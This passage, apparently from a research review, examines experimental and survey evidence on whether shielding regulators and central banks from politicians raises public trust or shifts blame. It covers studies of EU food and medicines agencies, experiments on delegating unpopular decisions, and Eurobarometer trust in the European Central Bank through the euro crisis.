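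The two experiments used different questions in different countries, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the match means that Feinstein's result gives no particular reason to think that protection from politicians added anything. The result doesn't show that protection is useless either, since scientists whom a minister can fire may not stay expert for long, or may keep quiet about what they know. A government choosing between insulated experts and direct political control can learn something from the combined effect of expertise and protection, but it can't tell from that effect whether the legal protections themselves improved public opinion.

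### Independence without the extra expertise

Mazepus and Rimkutė (2026), in *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy*, varied an agency's independence separately from its expertise. They surveyed 1,519 people in Slovakia and Finland, again about the European Food Safety Authority. Participants read that the agency had recommended rules for storing aged meat safely, and that their national parliament was pressing it to change its advice. In one version the agency agreed to adjust the advice to suit parliament, and in the other it refused.

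People who read that the agency had refused rated its advice 0.65 points more independent of politicians on a seven-point scale, but they did not see the agency as more legitimate. The legitimacy score averaged four questions, including whether people trusted the agency, so it measures trust more closely than Feinstein's single question does. With about 760 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as Feinstein's.

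Mazepus and Rimkutė also compared these groups with people who had read nothing about political pressure. Legitimacy averaged 4.64 among those people, but 4.20 among people who read that the agency had stood firm, and it was similarly low among those who read that it had given in. The comparison was not planned, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that a public quarrel with politicians may damage an agency's legitimacy whether the agency stands firm or gives in. If so, independence might help mainly by preventing such quarrels, and do little to repair the damage once one has begun.

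In this experiment, an EU agency that defies a national parliament shows independence from politicians, but it also overrides people whom the readers elected. Some readers may have admired its integrity while others resented a distant body for ignoring their representatives, and the average would hide both reactions. Mazepus and Rimkutė suggest something similar. The result might differ for a national agency that stands up to a single minister, or for one whose legal protections prevent ministers from interfering at all.

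The same experiment varied how the agency supported its advice. Some readers learned that the World Health Organization and food regulators in Japan, New Zealand and Canada had endorsed it. This raised legitimacy ratings by 0.20 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation, compared with giving no supporting information. Learning about the studies of mould and bacteria behind the advice raised ratings by only 0.08 points, which could be due to chance. The effect of the endorsements was no longer statistically significant once Mazepus and Rimkutė accounted for differences between the two countries.

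The weak effect of scientific evidence seems to conflict with the strong effect of expertise in the glyphosate experiment. Perhaps people discount science once politicians are arguing about it. The wording also differed. The Dutch readers learned that the agency had followed the highest standards, while the Slovaks and Finns got details about bacteria and had to judge the quality of the evidence themselves.

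A warm message also seemed to raise the agency's legitimacy slightly. After rating the agency once, everyone read a real statement in which it expressed care for consumers and their families, and then rated it again. Among people who had read that the agency refused to give in and had outside endorsements, for example, legitimacy rose from 4.32 to 4.49. But no group rated the agency twice without seeing the statement, so some of the rise may come from being asked twice. If the effect is real, an agency can gain a little goodwill by publishing a friendly statement, which is far easier than getting a new law on dismissals passed.

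### Opinions people already hold

Independence matters most for credibility if it persuades people who dislike an agency's conclusions. *Independent agencies, credible policies?* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc 2025) tested whether seeing the European Food Safety Authority as more independent made its scientific work more credible. The participants were stakeholders in EU food safety regulation, rather than the general public. In the ordinary survey answers, those who considered the agency more independent tended to find its work more credible. But the experiment produced no consistent evidence that independence caused the higher credibility. Stakeholders' existing positions on the issue had a large influence.

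The most likely reason for the mismatch is that people's opinions about the issue affect their answers about both independence and credibility. A campaigner who thinks a chemical is dangerous may reject a finding that it is safe and conclude that industry or politicians influenced the agency. A manufacturer may welcome the same finding and see no reason to doubt the agency's independence. Perceived independence and credibility would then rise and fall together, even if better legal protection changed neither person's mind.

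Alon-Barkat and Busuioc still call independence necessary, though only part of the solution. Their experiment supports the claim that independence is not enough better than the claim that it is necessary. It tested the effect of making an agency seem more independent when people already saw it as quite independent. An agency might lose credibility if people discovered that politicians had written its findings, but the experiment did not test that.

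Prior opinions probably matter less when people have hardly thought about the subject. In the glyphosate experiment, 55% of participants were neutral about the weedkiller or had no opinion, and two-thirds said they were not very familiar with the agency. The passage on expertise worked about equally well whatever people thought of glyphosate. Stakeholders are harder to persuade because they know the subject and often have something to lose. They are also the most likely to challenge a regulator in court or in the press, so the disappointing result among them matters.

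A much larger experiment, with about 5,000 people in the Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland and France, could show whether ordinary citizens respond differently. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues describe it in a conference paper, *Independent agencies, credible policies?* They ran it a few weeks after the EU approved the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. Some participants read about the European Medicines Agency's legal independence from EU institutions and member states, while others read fairly neutral facts about the agency. The researchers then asked participants how credible they found the agency's assessment of the vaccine and whether they would get vaccinated.

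This design suits the question unusually well. It varies information about independence without adding praise for the agency's scientists, and it concerns an agency that was in the news and a decision that affected people's own health. The team registered its plan in advance and confirmed that the passage changed how independent people thought the agency was, but it does not appear to have published the results. Studies that find no effect are often harder to publish, so the missing results are a reason to be a little more sceptical of the positive findings elsewhere, though only a weak one, because papers also stall for many other reasons.

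In a smaller experiment on the same agency, Rimkutė and Mazepus (*A widening authority–legitimacy gap in EU regulatory governance?*, 2023) asked 812 Dutch local politicians about its approval of a vaccine in an imagined new pandemic. The experiment found no evidence that stressing the approval's scientific basis made the agency seem more legitimate, or that objections from national politicians or citizens made it seem less so. The local politicians already considered the agency highly legitimate, which left little room for improvement. They may also have been more used to political disagreement than the Slovaks and Finns who read about aged meat.

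### When politicians decide their own pay

Independence should be most valuable where politicians have an obvious conflict of interest, as when they set their own salaries. Britain and Sweden have given that decision to separate bodies. Pedersen and Pedersen (2019), in *Citizen Attitudes on Politicians' Pay*, tested whether doing so makes people more willing to accept the outcome. About 2,000 Danes took part, and most of them read that a commission had proposed either raising or cutting the pay of members of parliament. In one version, the current politicians had chosen the commission's members, most of whom were former politicians. In the other, the commission was completely independent and made up of labour market experts.

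| Commission | Support for a pay rise (0 to 1) | Support for a pay cut (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to politicians | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Independent experts | 0.30 | 0.68 |

Independence raised support for a politicians' pay rise by 0.05, or 5% of the scale, but had no effect on support for a pay cut. This fits the idea that independence helps only when people suspect self-interest, since politicians don't gain financially from cutting their own pay. But the effect on support for the pay rise is small for a case where independence should help, compared with 3% to 4% for protected experts in Feinstein's study. The treatment also combined independence with expertise, so independence alone may have had an even smaller effect.

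People's existing trust in politicians made a much bigger difference. Pedersen and Pedersen estimate that support for a pay rise was 0.17 among people with fairly low trust and 0.38 among people with fairly high trust, a gap four times the effect of making the commission independent. However, the researchers could not assign trust at random, so other differences between the groups may contribute to the gap.

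The experiment also measured trust in the politicians who had delegated the decision separately from support for the decision itself. Neither the type of commission nor its proposal changed how well-meaning or competent people thought politicians were. Politicians who give up control over their own pay may find voters slightly more willing to accept a rise, but they are unlikely to be trusted more for it. A hypothetical proposal is a weak stimulus, though, and a real pay cut might have had more effect on trust.

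Pedersen and Pedersen asked people how much they thought members of parliament had influenced the commission's proposal. People saw less influence when the commission was independent. But their average estimate for the independent commission, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56 when it proposed a rise and 0.37 when it proposed a cut, even though the commission was described identically in both cases. People apparently inferred influence from the decision itself, and suspected that politicians were behind it if it benefited politicians.

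Legal protections can't easily make an agency look independent, because people judge its independence partly by what it decides. An agency that raises interest rates before an election may look independent, while one that cuts them may seem to be serving the government, even if the same economists made both decisions for good reasons. Telling people about these protections may help least when a decision looks suspicious, which is when the agency most needs people to believe it is independent.

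### What people assume before they read

An experiment can only measure the effect of information that changes what people believe. Suppose 80% of Americans already assume that regulators employ protected experts. A passage that confirms this will have little effect on them, so an average effect of 0.2 points could reflect a one-point effect among the other 20%. The experiment would then understate how much people value protected experts and how much legitimacy an agency might lose if it got rid of them.

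The passage on public comments added 3.29 points to agreement that the public could take part, and the passage on presidential control added 3.62 points to agreement that the president had influenced the policy. Perceived expertise rose by only 0.30 points. Feinstein suggests that many people may already expect agencies to use experts, and therefore treats the measured effect as a minimum.

That argument works better for expertise than for independence, because Feinstein's check did not measure how independent people thought the agency was. It also can't explain the aged-meat experiment, where people's beliefs about independence moved by 0.65 points but legitimacy did not change accordingly. If people had valued the agency's independence highly, a change of that size should have had some effect on legitimacy, unless positive and negative reactions to the agency's stand against parliament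 cancelled each other out.

If people already assume that an agency is protected from politics, removing that protection could have a larger effect than describing it. The glyphosate experiment found a similar asymmetry for an agency's general reputation. Some participants read that the agency had a good record of performance, lawful procedure and moral conduct, and others read that it had a bad one. The good record barely changed legitimacy, from 4.38 with no information to 4.51, but the bad record cut it to 3.23, a fall of about four-fifths of a standard deviation. An agency may similarly gain little from announcing that politicians cannot interfere, but lose a lot when people learn that politicians have interfered. Feinstein's passage on presidential control gives only patchy support for this, since it clearly lowered legitimacy for at most one decision.

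### One paragraph and years of experience

These experiments measure how people react within minutes to text that researchers made sure they read. Feinstein excluded anyone who failed one of four attention checks. Outside an experiment, few people would hear of the rules on dismissing regulators, so a vignette probably exaggerates how much the legal rules alone would affect public opinion.

These experiments could also understate the effect of living with an independent agency. People who watch a regulator rule against governments of both parties for twenty years get much stronger evidence than a paragraph gives them, and they may come to believe in its independence without knowing any of the law. Most of the experiments used agencies that people knew little about. Views of a famous institution may be harder to change, and researchers have tried a separate information experiment on the US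 Federal Reserve.

The most important thing these experiments leave out is insulation's effect on performance, because their vignettes describe the same decision whether or not the agency is insulated. In the glyphosate experiment, a short account of the agency's bad record changed its perceived legitimacy about six times as much as describing experts as protected did in Feinstein's experiment. Over the years, insulation could raise trust far more than a survey description of it does if it keeps an agency from acquiring such a record, but it could do just as much damage if it lets an agency go on failing because no politician can step in.

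## Experiments on who gets blamed when decisions are delegated

The experiments on independence measured how people rate an agency, but the politicians who set one up may care more about their own ratings. Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and hand out favours in person, and Fiorina suspected modern legislators of doing much the same. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble on strict conditions. In 1986 the economist Vaubel similarly argued that the lending governments want these conditions but would rather have borrowers resent the IMF for them.

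If delegating a decision shifts blame from politicians to an agency, the agency may lose public trust. When a regulator lets water bills rise by 20% and customers blame it rather than the minister, the minister keeps some votes, but the customers are still angry and may trust the regulator less.

### A game with real money

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether delegation shifts blame by letting people pay to punish other players. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. One player, the dictator, could choose between two ways to divide 20 points (worth about $2.40 each) or make a second player, the delegate, choose. The fair split gave everyone 5 points. The unfair split gave the dictator and the delegate 9 each, and the other two players, the receivers, 1 each. Afterwards, one receiver could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the other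 players.

| What happened | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Dictator delegated, delegate chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Dictator delegated, delegate chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Dictator chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Delegating cut the dictator's punishment for an unfair split by about 70%. The dictator and the delegate together lost about as many points either way (5.0 without delegation and 5.3 with it), so almost all the blame the dictator avoided moved to the delegate. If voters behave like these receivers, the agency takes on the blame a minister avoids by delegating an unpopular decision.

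The dictators seem to have expected this. When receivers could punish, 56% of dictators delegated, compared with 17% in a version without punishment. Dictators who delegated ended up with 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. When other students played ten rounds in changing groups, receivers kept punishing mainly the delegate, and dictators delegated more often in the last five rounds (66%) than in the first five (53%).

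Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments with a measure of responsibility based on how much each person's action raised the chance of the unfair split. In the main version of the game, 17% of dictators chose the unfair split themselves, 56% delegated, and about 40% of delegates then chose the unfair split. Before anyone moved, the chance of an unfair split was therefore 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 39%. Delegating raised it to about 40%, and a delegate who chose the unfair split raised it to 100%. By this measure, a receiver who guessed these rates correctly would hold that delegate responsible for nearly everything. Real receivers were a little harder on the dictators and gave them a quarter of the punishment.

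On this measure, delegation protects politicians from blame only if the delegate might well have decided otherwise. In Rogoff's model, the government deliberately appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This makes painfully high interest rates more likely, so the government should keep a good part of the blame for them.

Receivers were more forgiving than this reasoning suggests. In one variant, dictators could choose the fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split themselves. Delegating was the only way to get the unfair split, so it should have looked suspicious. Yet when the delegate chose the unfair split, dictators lost only 1.53 points, not clearly more than the 1.31 in the main version. Delegates lost fewer points than in the main version, 2.85 rather than 3.96.

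Having a person to blame helped the dictators. When they could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of the unfair split, they lost 2.98 points if the die produced that split, compared with 4.64 if they chose it directly. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), which studied delegation to an artificial agent, found instead that people who delegated fared better after a bad outcome if a machine had caused it than if a human delegate had. After good outcomes, the type of delegate made no difference. Perhaps people blame a machine that performs a task more readily than they blame a die.

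Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, ran the game online with American students and found the same pattern of punishment. When receivers could give rewards instead, dictators received larger rewards for choosing the fair split themselves than for delegating to someone who chose it. A government that gives up control of interest rates may therefore escape blame for a recession but also lose credit for a boom.

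### Agencies with no power to choose

A game about dividing points is very different from government, and *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* (Hill 2015) raises a more basic objection. Players may not think an unequal split is wrong, in which case their punishments don't measure blame. Receivers might just dislike seeing others with nine points. That can't fully explain the punishments, because the dictator and the delegate had nine points each and receivers still punished whichever of them had chosen the split. But the objection is a fair reason to ask people about blame directly.

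Hill gave participants short descriptions of a legislature that delegates policy to an administrative agency and asked them to rate how blameworthy each body was. Participants blamed the legislature significantly less when it had delegated than when it produced the outcome itself, even if the agency was effectively powerless to change the result.

This result doesn't fit Bartling and Fischbacher's measure well. A powerless agency can't raise the chance of a bad outcome, so by that measure the legislature should have kept all the blame. People may partly blame whoever acted last, or whoever's name is on the decision.

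Hill's result also counts against the idea that politicians insulate agencies mainly to avoid blame. If voters react as Hill's participants did, politicians can escape some blame by delegating to an agency they still control, so they have little reason to grant it a separate budget and a head they can't dismiss. Real voters would also hear from an opposition with good reason to point out who controlled the agency. Still, on this evidence, blame shifting explains why politicians create agencies better than it explains why they make them independent.

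### Potholes in Normaltown

James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, tested whether delegating road maintenance changes how much citizens blame politicians for bad roads. They asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in Normaltown, where elected politicians funded road maintenance, and showed them photographs of badly damaged streets. Participants rated the streets' quality at about 9 out of 100, so they clearly saw a failure. They then read information from the local government's website about who managed the work, and rated how much the politicians were to blame.

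| Who managed road maintenance | Average blame of politicians (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| No information | 75.4 |
| Politicians | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the local government | 76.4 |
| A private firm | 77.9 |

People blamed politicians 4.2 points less (about a fifth of a standard deviation) when a unit inside the local government managed the work than when the politicians managed it themselves. When a private firm managed it, blame was 2.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. James and colleagues suggest that English people distrust private firms in public services and so blame politicians for hiring one.

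That explanation may be unnecessary, because the difference between the unit and the firm was only 1.5 points and could be due to chance. With 250 people in each group, the experiment would have missed a real effect of 2.7 points about two times in three. So it gives little reason to think that contracting out works differently from delegating inside government.

A much larger replication supports this reading. In *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”*, Walker, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, including participants in Hong Kong and South Korea. They again found that politicians can lower blame by telling people about delegation, and this time contracting out to a private firm, the exception in the original experiment, also reduced blame. The effects were typically weaker in East Asia, as Walker and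 colleagues had expected on cultural grounds.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, found a similar effect among more than 1,500 Americans, who blamed public bodies less for a failed service when a partnership with private firms had delivered it. Involving citizens in designing the service also reduced blame of the government, but only when the government ran the service itself. Politicians may therefore be able to reduce blame by involving citizens instead of giving up control.

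In the Normaltown experiment, telling people that the unit or the firm managed the service did not reduce blame compared with telling them nothing. People who were told nothing may have assumed that a unit inside the local government managed it. James and colleagues found that arrangement described on the websites of 16 of the 20 English local governments they checked. If people did assume this, the experiment mainly shows that politicians are blamed more when they manage a failing service themselves, rather than that delegation reduces blame.

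The unit in Normaltown also had no protection from politicians, who could presumably have replaced its managers at any time. Putting a manager between voters and politicians seems to reduce blame a little even without that protection. No participants read about fixed terms or limits on dismissal, so the experiment didn't test whether insulation would reduce blame further.

### Bank bailouts in Germany

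*Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany* (Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues, 2025) examines a far more independent body. After the euro area's banking crisis, member states gave an EU authority the job of supervising their largest banks. Sadeh and colleagues expected this to shield national governments from blame when a bank fails.

In a conjoint experiment, 1,724 participants in Germany each chose repeatedly between two imaginary parties whose profiles differed at random in many ways at once. Each profile listed nine facts, including whether the party was in government, its views on the EU, whether the German or the EU authority had supervised banks, and how much of a bank rescue taxpayers had paid for.

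A taxpayer-funded bailout reduced support for governing parties. Sadeh and colleagues put the loss at 12% to 18%, but these figures appear to be coefficients from a probit statistical model, not percentages of the vote. A coefficient of −0.12 means that the chance of someone choosing the party fell by at most about five percentage points.

The loss was larger when the EU authority did most or all of the supervising, with a coefficient of −0.19 rather than −0.12. The abstract describes the effect as worse under EU supervision, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the conclusion states more cautiously that delegation on average did not change who got the blame. Even allowing for the usual margin of error, EU supervision could have saved governing parties at most about one percentage point of support.

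Eurosceptic governing parties did seem to lose more support after a bailout when the EU authority was in charge, and the effect was greatest for the most anti-EU parties. Left-wing governments showed a similar but statistically weaker pattern. Sadeh and colleagues think these parties' supporters blame them for giving away authority. They tested many subgroups, though, so some of these differences could be flukes.

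A bigger problem with treating lost support as blame is that bailouts also reduced support for opposition parties, which it makes little sense to blame for a bailout. Large governing parties lost only about half as much support as all the others. The likely reason is that each imaginary party came with its own set of events, so participants were partly choosing between a country that had a bailout and one that didn't. If much of the lost support reflected dislike of the bailout itself, there was less blame to shift to an EU authority, and the experiment was a weaker test of blame shifting than its size suggests.

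### Why the results might differ

The studies differ most obviously in what they compared. In Zurich and Normaltown, the alternative to delegation was a decision-maker or politician who did the job personally. In Germany, the alternative to the EU authority was BaFin, a national regulator that is already formally independent of the government. Moving supervision from one agency to another may shift little blame because politicians were not doing the supervising in either case. Only about a quarter of participants knew that BaFin was independent, but the EU authority did not protect governments from blame among the rest either. They may have assumed that any national regulator was somewhat independent of ministers.

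It may also matter whether a politician created the agency or inherited it, although choosing to delegate doesn't seem to attract much blame unless people object to the choice itself. The receivers in Zurich knew that the dictator had chosen to delegate and mostly forgave it. Supporters of a Eurosceptic party have an obvious objection when that party lets an EU body supervise the country's banks, and would probably mind a national agency less. However, the profiles stated only who supervised the banks, not who had made the arrangement, so participants had to guess whether the governing party was responsible.

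The decision to delegate was also far easier to notice in some experiments than in others. Normaltown's residents read about road management right after seeing the potholes. For the Germans, the bank supervisor was one of nine lines about each party, shown along with news about recessions and their own incomes. By the last of eleven choices, the typical participant took 21 seconds to compare both parties, so many may have skipped the line about supervision. That could explain why EU supervision had little effect on average, though not why it hurt Eurosceptic parties.

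It is harder to assess how the size of the loss affects blame. An unfair split cost each receiver about $10, while a banking crisis can put people out of work. Sadeh and colleagues argue that voters will demand a scapegoat for losses on that scale, and that governments can easily blame the EU authority. It is at least as plausible that a disaster makes voters ask why the government let an agency handle something so important. None of these studies compared a minor failure with a catastrophe under the same form of delegation, so we don't know whether delegation still protects politicians from blame after a disaster.

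Finally, the studies measured different things. It is easy to rate a politician four points lower on a scale of blame, and the change may not affect anyone's vote. People choose parties for many reasons, and in the German experiment a party's view of the EU mattered far more than a bailout. Delegation could therefore reduce blame slightly without changing support for the government.

### What happens to the agency

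These experiments mostly concern whether delegation spares politicians blame, not whether it builds trust in agencies. James and colleagues asked only about blame of politicians, and Walker and colleagues' findings also concern politicians. Sadeh and colleagues measured support for parties, not attitudes to the bank supervisor. People who blamed politicians less may have blamed the agency instead, or nobody in particular.

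Bartling and Fischbacher measured what happened to the delegate, who took most of the punishment. Hill's participants also rated the agencies. In Overman's comparison of European tax offices, dissatisfied taxpayers likewise blamed the agency.

In *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025) add evidence from 2,277 people in Germany. Participants read that satisfaction with street cleaning in an imaginary town had either fallen from 95% to 80% or risen from 80% to 95%. They then rated the mayor and the street-cleaning unit on scales from 1 to 7.

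| Judgement | Mayor | Cleaning unit |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the decline | 4.19 | 4.73 |
| Should face consequences for the decline | 4.31 | 4.79 |
| Responsible for the improvement | 4.33 | 4.75 |
| Should get a reward for the improvement | 3.51 | 4.10 |

The unit got more of both the blame and the credit than the mayor did. People were more willing to penalise it for a decline than to reward it for an equal improvement, so an agency with good results half the time and bad results the other half might lose standing overall. The gap between mayor and unit was modest, so delegation does not free the mayor from responsibility. Albrecht and colleagues didn't vary how the town ran its street cleaning, so they can't show whether more autonomy would have moved more blame to the unit.

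None of these studies measured trust in the agency, and blame is an imperfect substitute. People who blame an agency for one bad outcome may stop trusting it, or they may decide that even good agencies make mistakes. They might even blame a central bank for a painful rise in interest rates but trust it more for having done something unpopular. But an agency that is repeatedly blamed for bad outcomes will probably lose trust.

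If blame does reduce trust, that is another reason to expect trust in an insulated agency to depend heavily on results, and trust in the politicians to rise and fall less. A realistic test would also have to let politicians and the agency argue over who was at fault, which nobody did in these experiments. During the euro crisis, for example, national leaders blamed the European Central Bank for hardship.

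## Trust in the European Central Bank through the euro crisis

The European Central Bank (ECB) was a convenient target for national leaders because voters cannot punish it and governments cannot dismiss its president. It has set interest rates for the euro area since 1999, and pollsters have asked Europeans throughout whether they trust it. Its legal protection from political control has hardly changed, but trust in it collapsed during the euro crisis and then partly recovered. The bank is therefore a useful case for separating the effect of insulation from the effects of the agency's actions and the economy.

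### A bank that governments cannot instruct

The EU treaties forbid the ECB's decision-makers to take instructions from any government or EU institution, and forbid governments to try to influence them. The president and the five other members of the executive board each serve a single eight-year term, so none of them has to campaign for a second. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a board member, and only if the bank asks. The bank pays its costs out of its own income. Members of the European Parliament regularly question the president but cannot overrule the bank's decisions. Nearly all of these rules can change only if every member state agrees.

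For its first decade, the bank's main public act was setting one interest rate for the whole euro area to keep inflation just below 2%. A higher rate benefits savers and hurts borrowers, but few people thought of setting rates as politics. The crisis that began in 2008 forced the bank to make choices whose winners and losers were much easier to see.

Greece needed rescue loans from other European governments and the IMF in May 2010, and Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus needed them later. The ECB joined the European Commission and the IMF in the "troika", which negotiated the conditions of the loans and checked that governments met them. The conditions included cuts to pensions and public wages, which elected politicians normally decide.

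The bank also began buying the bonds of governments in trouble, which made it cheaper for them to borrow, but taxpayers elsewhere stood to share the loss if a government failed to repay. In September 2012 the bank offered to buy such bonds without a fixed limit, and in 2015 it began huge purchases of government bonds across the euro area. Bremer and Baccaro describe these later purchases as divisive in *Quantitative Easing and Trust in the ECB*. Some critics blamed the purchases for the rise of the radical right. According to *The political Phillips curve in the euro area*, the German newspaper *Bild* was still writing of the "expropriation" of savers in 2020.

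The ECB faced its starkest choice in Greece in the summer of 2015. Greeks were withdrawing their savings, and their banks could keep paying out only with emergency credit from the Greek central bank, which the ECB could cap. When the Greek government called a referendum on its creditors' terms, the ECB refused to raise the cap. The government closed the banks the next day and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day, a week before the vote. Critics thought the ECB was pressing Greeks to vote yes. Its defenders replied that lending more to banks that might be insolvent would have broken the ECB's rules and put other countries' money at risk. Either decision would have had political effects.

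Chang, in *The World's Most Powerful Technocratic Organization*, notes that the academic consensus in favour of independent central banks grew out of conventional monetary policy, and that pursuing their newer objectives redistributes more. Majone wanted elected politicians to make redistributive choices. If people resent insulated bodies most when those bodies make such choices, trust in the ECB should have fallen after 2010 even without any other cause.

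### Trust from 1999 to 2026

Eurobarometer asks people whether they tend to trust the ECB or tend not to. Researchers often report "net trust", the percentage who tend to trust it minus the percentage who tend not to. In *Trust in Central Banks*, the ECB economist Ehrmann (2024) traces net trust from 1999 to 2023. It stayed between about 20 and 30 percentage points for a decade, fell to a low of around −20 after the financial and debt crises, and then recovered slowly.

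Roth, Gros and Nowak-Lehmann (2014), in *Crisis and Citizens' Trust in the European Central Bank*, report that net trust in the twelve countries that had adopted the euro by 2001 fell from +29 in spring 2008 to −16 in November 2012. On average about a fifth of people had no opinion, so roughly 54% trusted the bank in 2008 and 32% in 2012. Ehrmann's low of −20 corresponds to about 30%. Press reports and studies sometimes give higher numbers because they leave out people with no opinion. Among people with an opinion, about 68% trusted the bank in 2008.

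In spring 2026, 53% of people in the euro area trusted the bank and 37% did not, according to the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026). Trust is therefore almost back to its level before the crisis, although the comparison is rough because the euro area now has 21 members. Distrust is still higher than in 2008, when it was probably about 25%. Many people who used to have no opinion of the bank now seem to distrust it.

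The fall was much larger in the countries that had to borrow. In Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain together, net trust fell from +34 to −50. In the other eight countries, which include the main creditors, it fell from +27 to −7. Spain had the largest fall.

| Country | Change in net trust, 2008 to 2012 | Trust the ECB, 2026 | Do not trust it, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | −98 | 44% | 45% |
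| Ireland | −67 | 61% | 25% |
| Greece | −65 | 26% | 68% |
| Portugal | −52 | 80% | 14% |
| Germany | −48 | 60% | 31% |
| Austria | −17 | 59% | 34% |
| France | −14 | 44% | 38% |

Trust in the bank followed the same trend in both groups of countries until the debt crisis began in May 2010, and then diverged. By November 2012 only 17% of Greeks and Spaniards trusted the bank. Greeks had already been evenly divided before the crisis, whereas net trust in Spain had been about +40.

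Trust has recovered even more unevenly across countries than it fell. Portugal and Ireland both had to accept troika programmes, yet Portugal's trust in the bank is now among the highest in the EU, and a clear majority of people in Ireland trust it. An unelected bank can therefore help to impose painful cuts on a country and still be trusted there a decade later. Trust has recovered least in Greece, though, where the crisis was longer and harsher and the banks closed in 2015. The closures can't explain the original fall in Greek trust, which had happened by 2012, but they may have slowed the recovery.

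### Unemployment

Roth and colleagues tested whether trust changed with the economy. They combined 305 survey results from the twelve countries between 1999 and 2012 with each country's unemployment, inflation and growth. Their statistical model uses only changes within each country over time.

Before the crisis, there was no significant link between unemployment and trust. From late 2008 onwards, each extra percentage point of unemployment went with 5.5 points less net trust. For five countries, the table multiplies that estimate by the change in unemployment from spring 2008 to November 2012 and compares the result with the actual change in trust.

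| Country | Change in unemployment (points) | Change in net trust implied by unemployment | Actual change in net trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | +17.5 | −96 | −65 |
| Spain | +16.6 | −91 | −98 |
| Ireland | +10.0 | −55 | −67 |
| Portugal | +7.5 | −41 | −52 |
| Germany | −2.8 | +15 | −48 |

The estimate fits Spain, Ireland and Portugal well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimate comes largely from those same countries. Without Spain and Ireland, it drops to 2.9 points and is no longer statistically significant. Without all four debtor countries, it is still 2.9, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. The link was also weak until the end of 2010 and became strong only from May 2011.

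Germany is an exception, because unemployment fell there while net trust in the bank fell by 48 points. Roth and colleagues suggest that Germans disliked the bank's wider role in the crisis, such as its support for government bonds. When they leave Germany out of the group of eight other countries, the link with unemployment reappears in that group too, at 7.1 points, though the evidence for it is still fairly weak.

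A harder problem is that unemployment rose most in the countries where the troika operated. A Greek who lost her job in 2011 may have been angry about the job, about the conditions the ECB helped to write, or about both, and all of it would appear in the model as an effect of unemployment. Roth and colleagues argue from the statistical properties of their data that they haven't left out any important variable. That seems too confident, because resentment of the troika would have risen and fallen with unemployment, making it very hard to detect.

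Spain provides some evidence that unemployment damaged trust in the ECB more than the troika did. It borrowed from other European governments only to rescue its banks, and the formal conditions mostly concerned those banks, so it never had a full troika programme like those in Greece, Ireland and Portugal. Yet trust fell by far the most in Spain, where unemployment rose about as much as in Greece. Using surveys of individuals, Ehrmann also reports that unemployed people trust the ECB less than others do, although they probably trust most institutions less.

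The ECB is not legally responsible for unemployment in the way it is for prices. Yet Ehrmann cites a study of 1999 to 2010 by Bursian and Fürth in which trust in the bank rose with growth and fell with unemployment and government debt, but did not depend on how far inflation was from the bank's target. Wälti found that people judge the bank by their own country's economy, though it has to set policy for the whole euro area. Apparently, people also judge an agency by results it was not set up to deliver.

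### Banks and the wider loss of trust

People might also have lost faith in the ECB because they lost faith in the EU or in banks generally. Ehrmann, Soudan and Stracca (2012), in *Explaining EU Citizens' Trust in the ECB in Normal and Crisis Times*, used the Eurobarometer surveys to identify factors correlated with trust in the ECB before the crisis, and found that the same factors could largely account for the fall in trust. The fall reflected the worsening economy, a general loss of trust in European institutions, and the severity of each country's banking problems, which people associated with the ECB. In the later review, Ehrmann writes that the banking problems explain a substantial share of the fall.

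This counts against the idea that the crisis made people newly resentful of an unelected bank, because the factors that mattered before the crisis should then have left much of the fall in trust unexplained. But the analysis stops in 2010, before most of the bond purchases and troika programmes, so it can't rule out resentment in the years that followed, when people had most reason for it and trust kept falling.

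Trust in the ECB fell more in countries with worse banking problems, but in a Dutch survey by Brouwer and de Haan, people whose own bank had needed a bailout trusted the ECB more than other people did. Perhaps they were grateful that their savings survived. People in a country with failing banks may blame the central bank for the trouble, while the customers it helped to protect think better of it.

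The evidence for a general loss of trust is stronger, because many people hardly distinguish between EU institutions. Eurobarometer respondents say whether they trust the EU, the Commission, the European Parliament and the ECB, one after another. Ehrmann calculates that slightly more than half of all respondents since 1999 gave the same answer for all four. The share was 28% in the survey's first six years and is now 58%. Some respondents probably repeat "tend to trust" without thinking because they are tired. But people's answers about different institutions are also closely related in a separate ECB survey, which uses a scale from 0 to 10.

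So although the ECB is legally independent of politicians, its reputation is still tied to theirs. People who are angry with the EU over migration or farm rules may also trust the bank less, and they may trust it more when the EU does something popular. Insulation could raise trust by making an agency look different from ordinary politics, but that won't happen if most people don't see a difference.

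### Resentment of a bank that voters cannot control

Kaltenthaler, Anderson and Miller (2010), in *Accountability and independent central banks*, compared individuals in a pre-crisis survey to find out whether Europeans distrust the ECB because they dislike its policies or because they think they can't control it. They conclude that people distrust the bank when they believe it can't be counted on to do the job Europeans have given it. Farvaque, Hayat and Mihailov (2017), in *Who Supports the ECB?*, summarise the finding rather differently, as stronger distrust among people who think the bank is too autonomous to reflect their own preferences.

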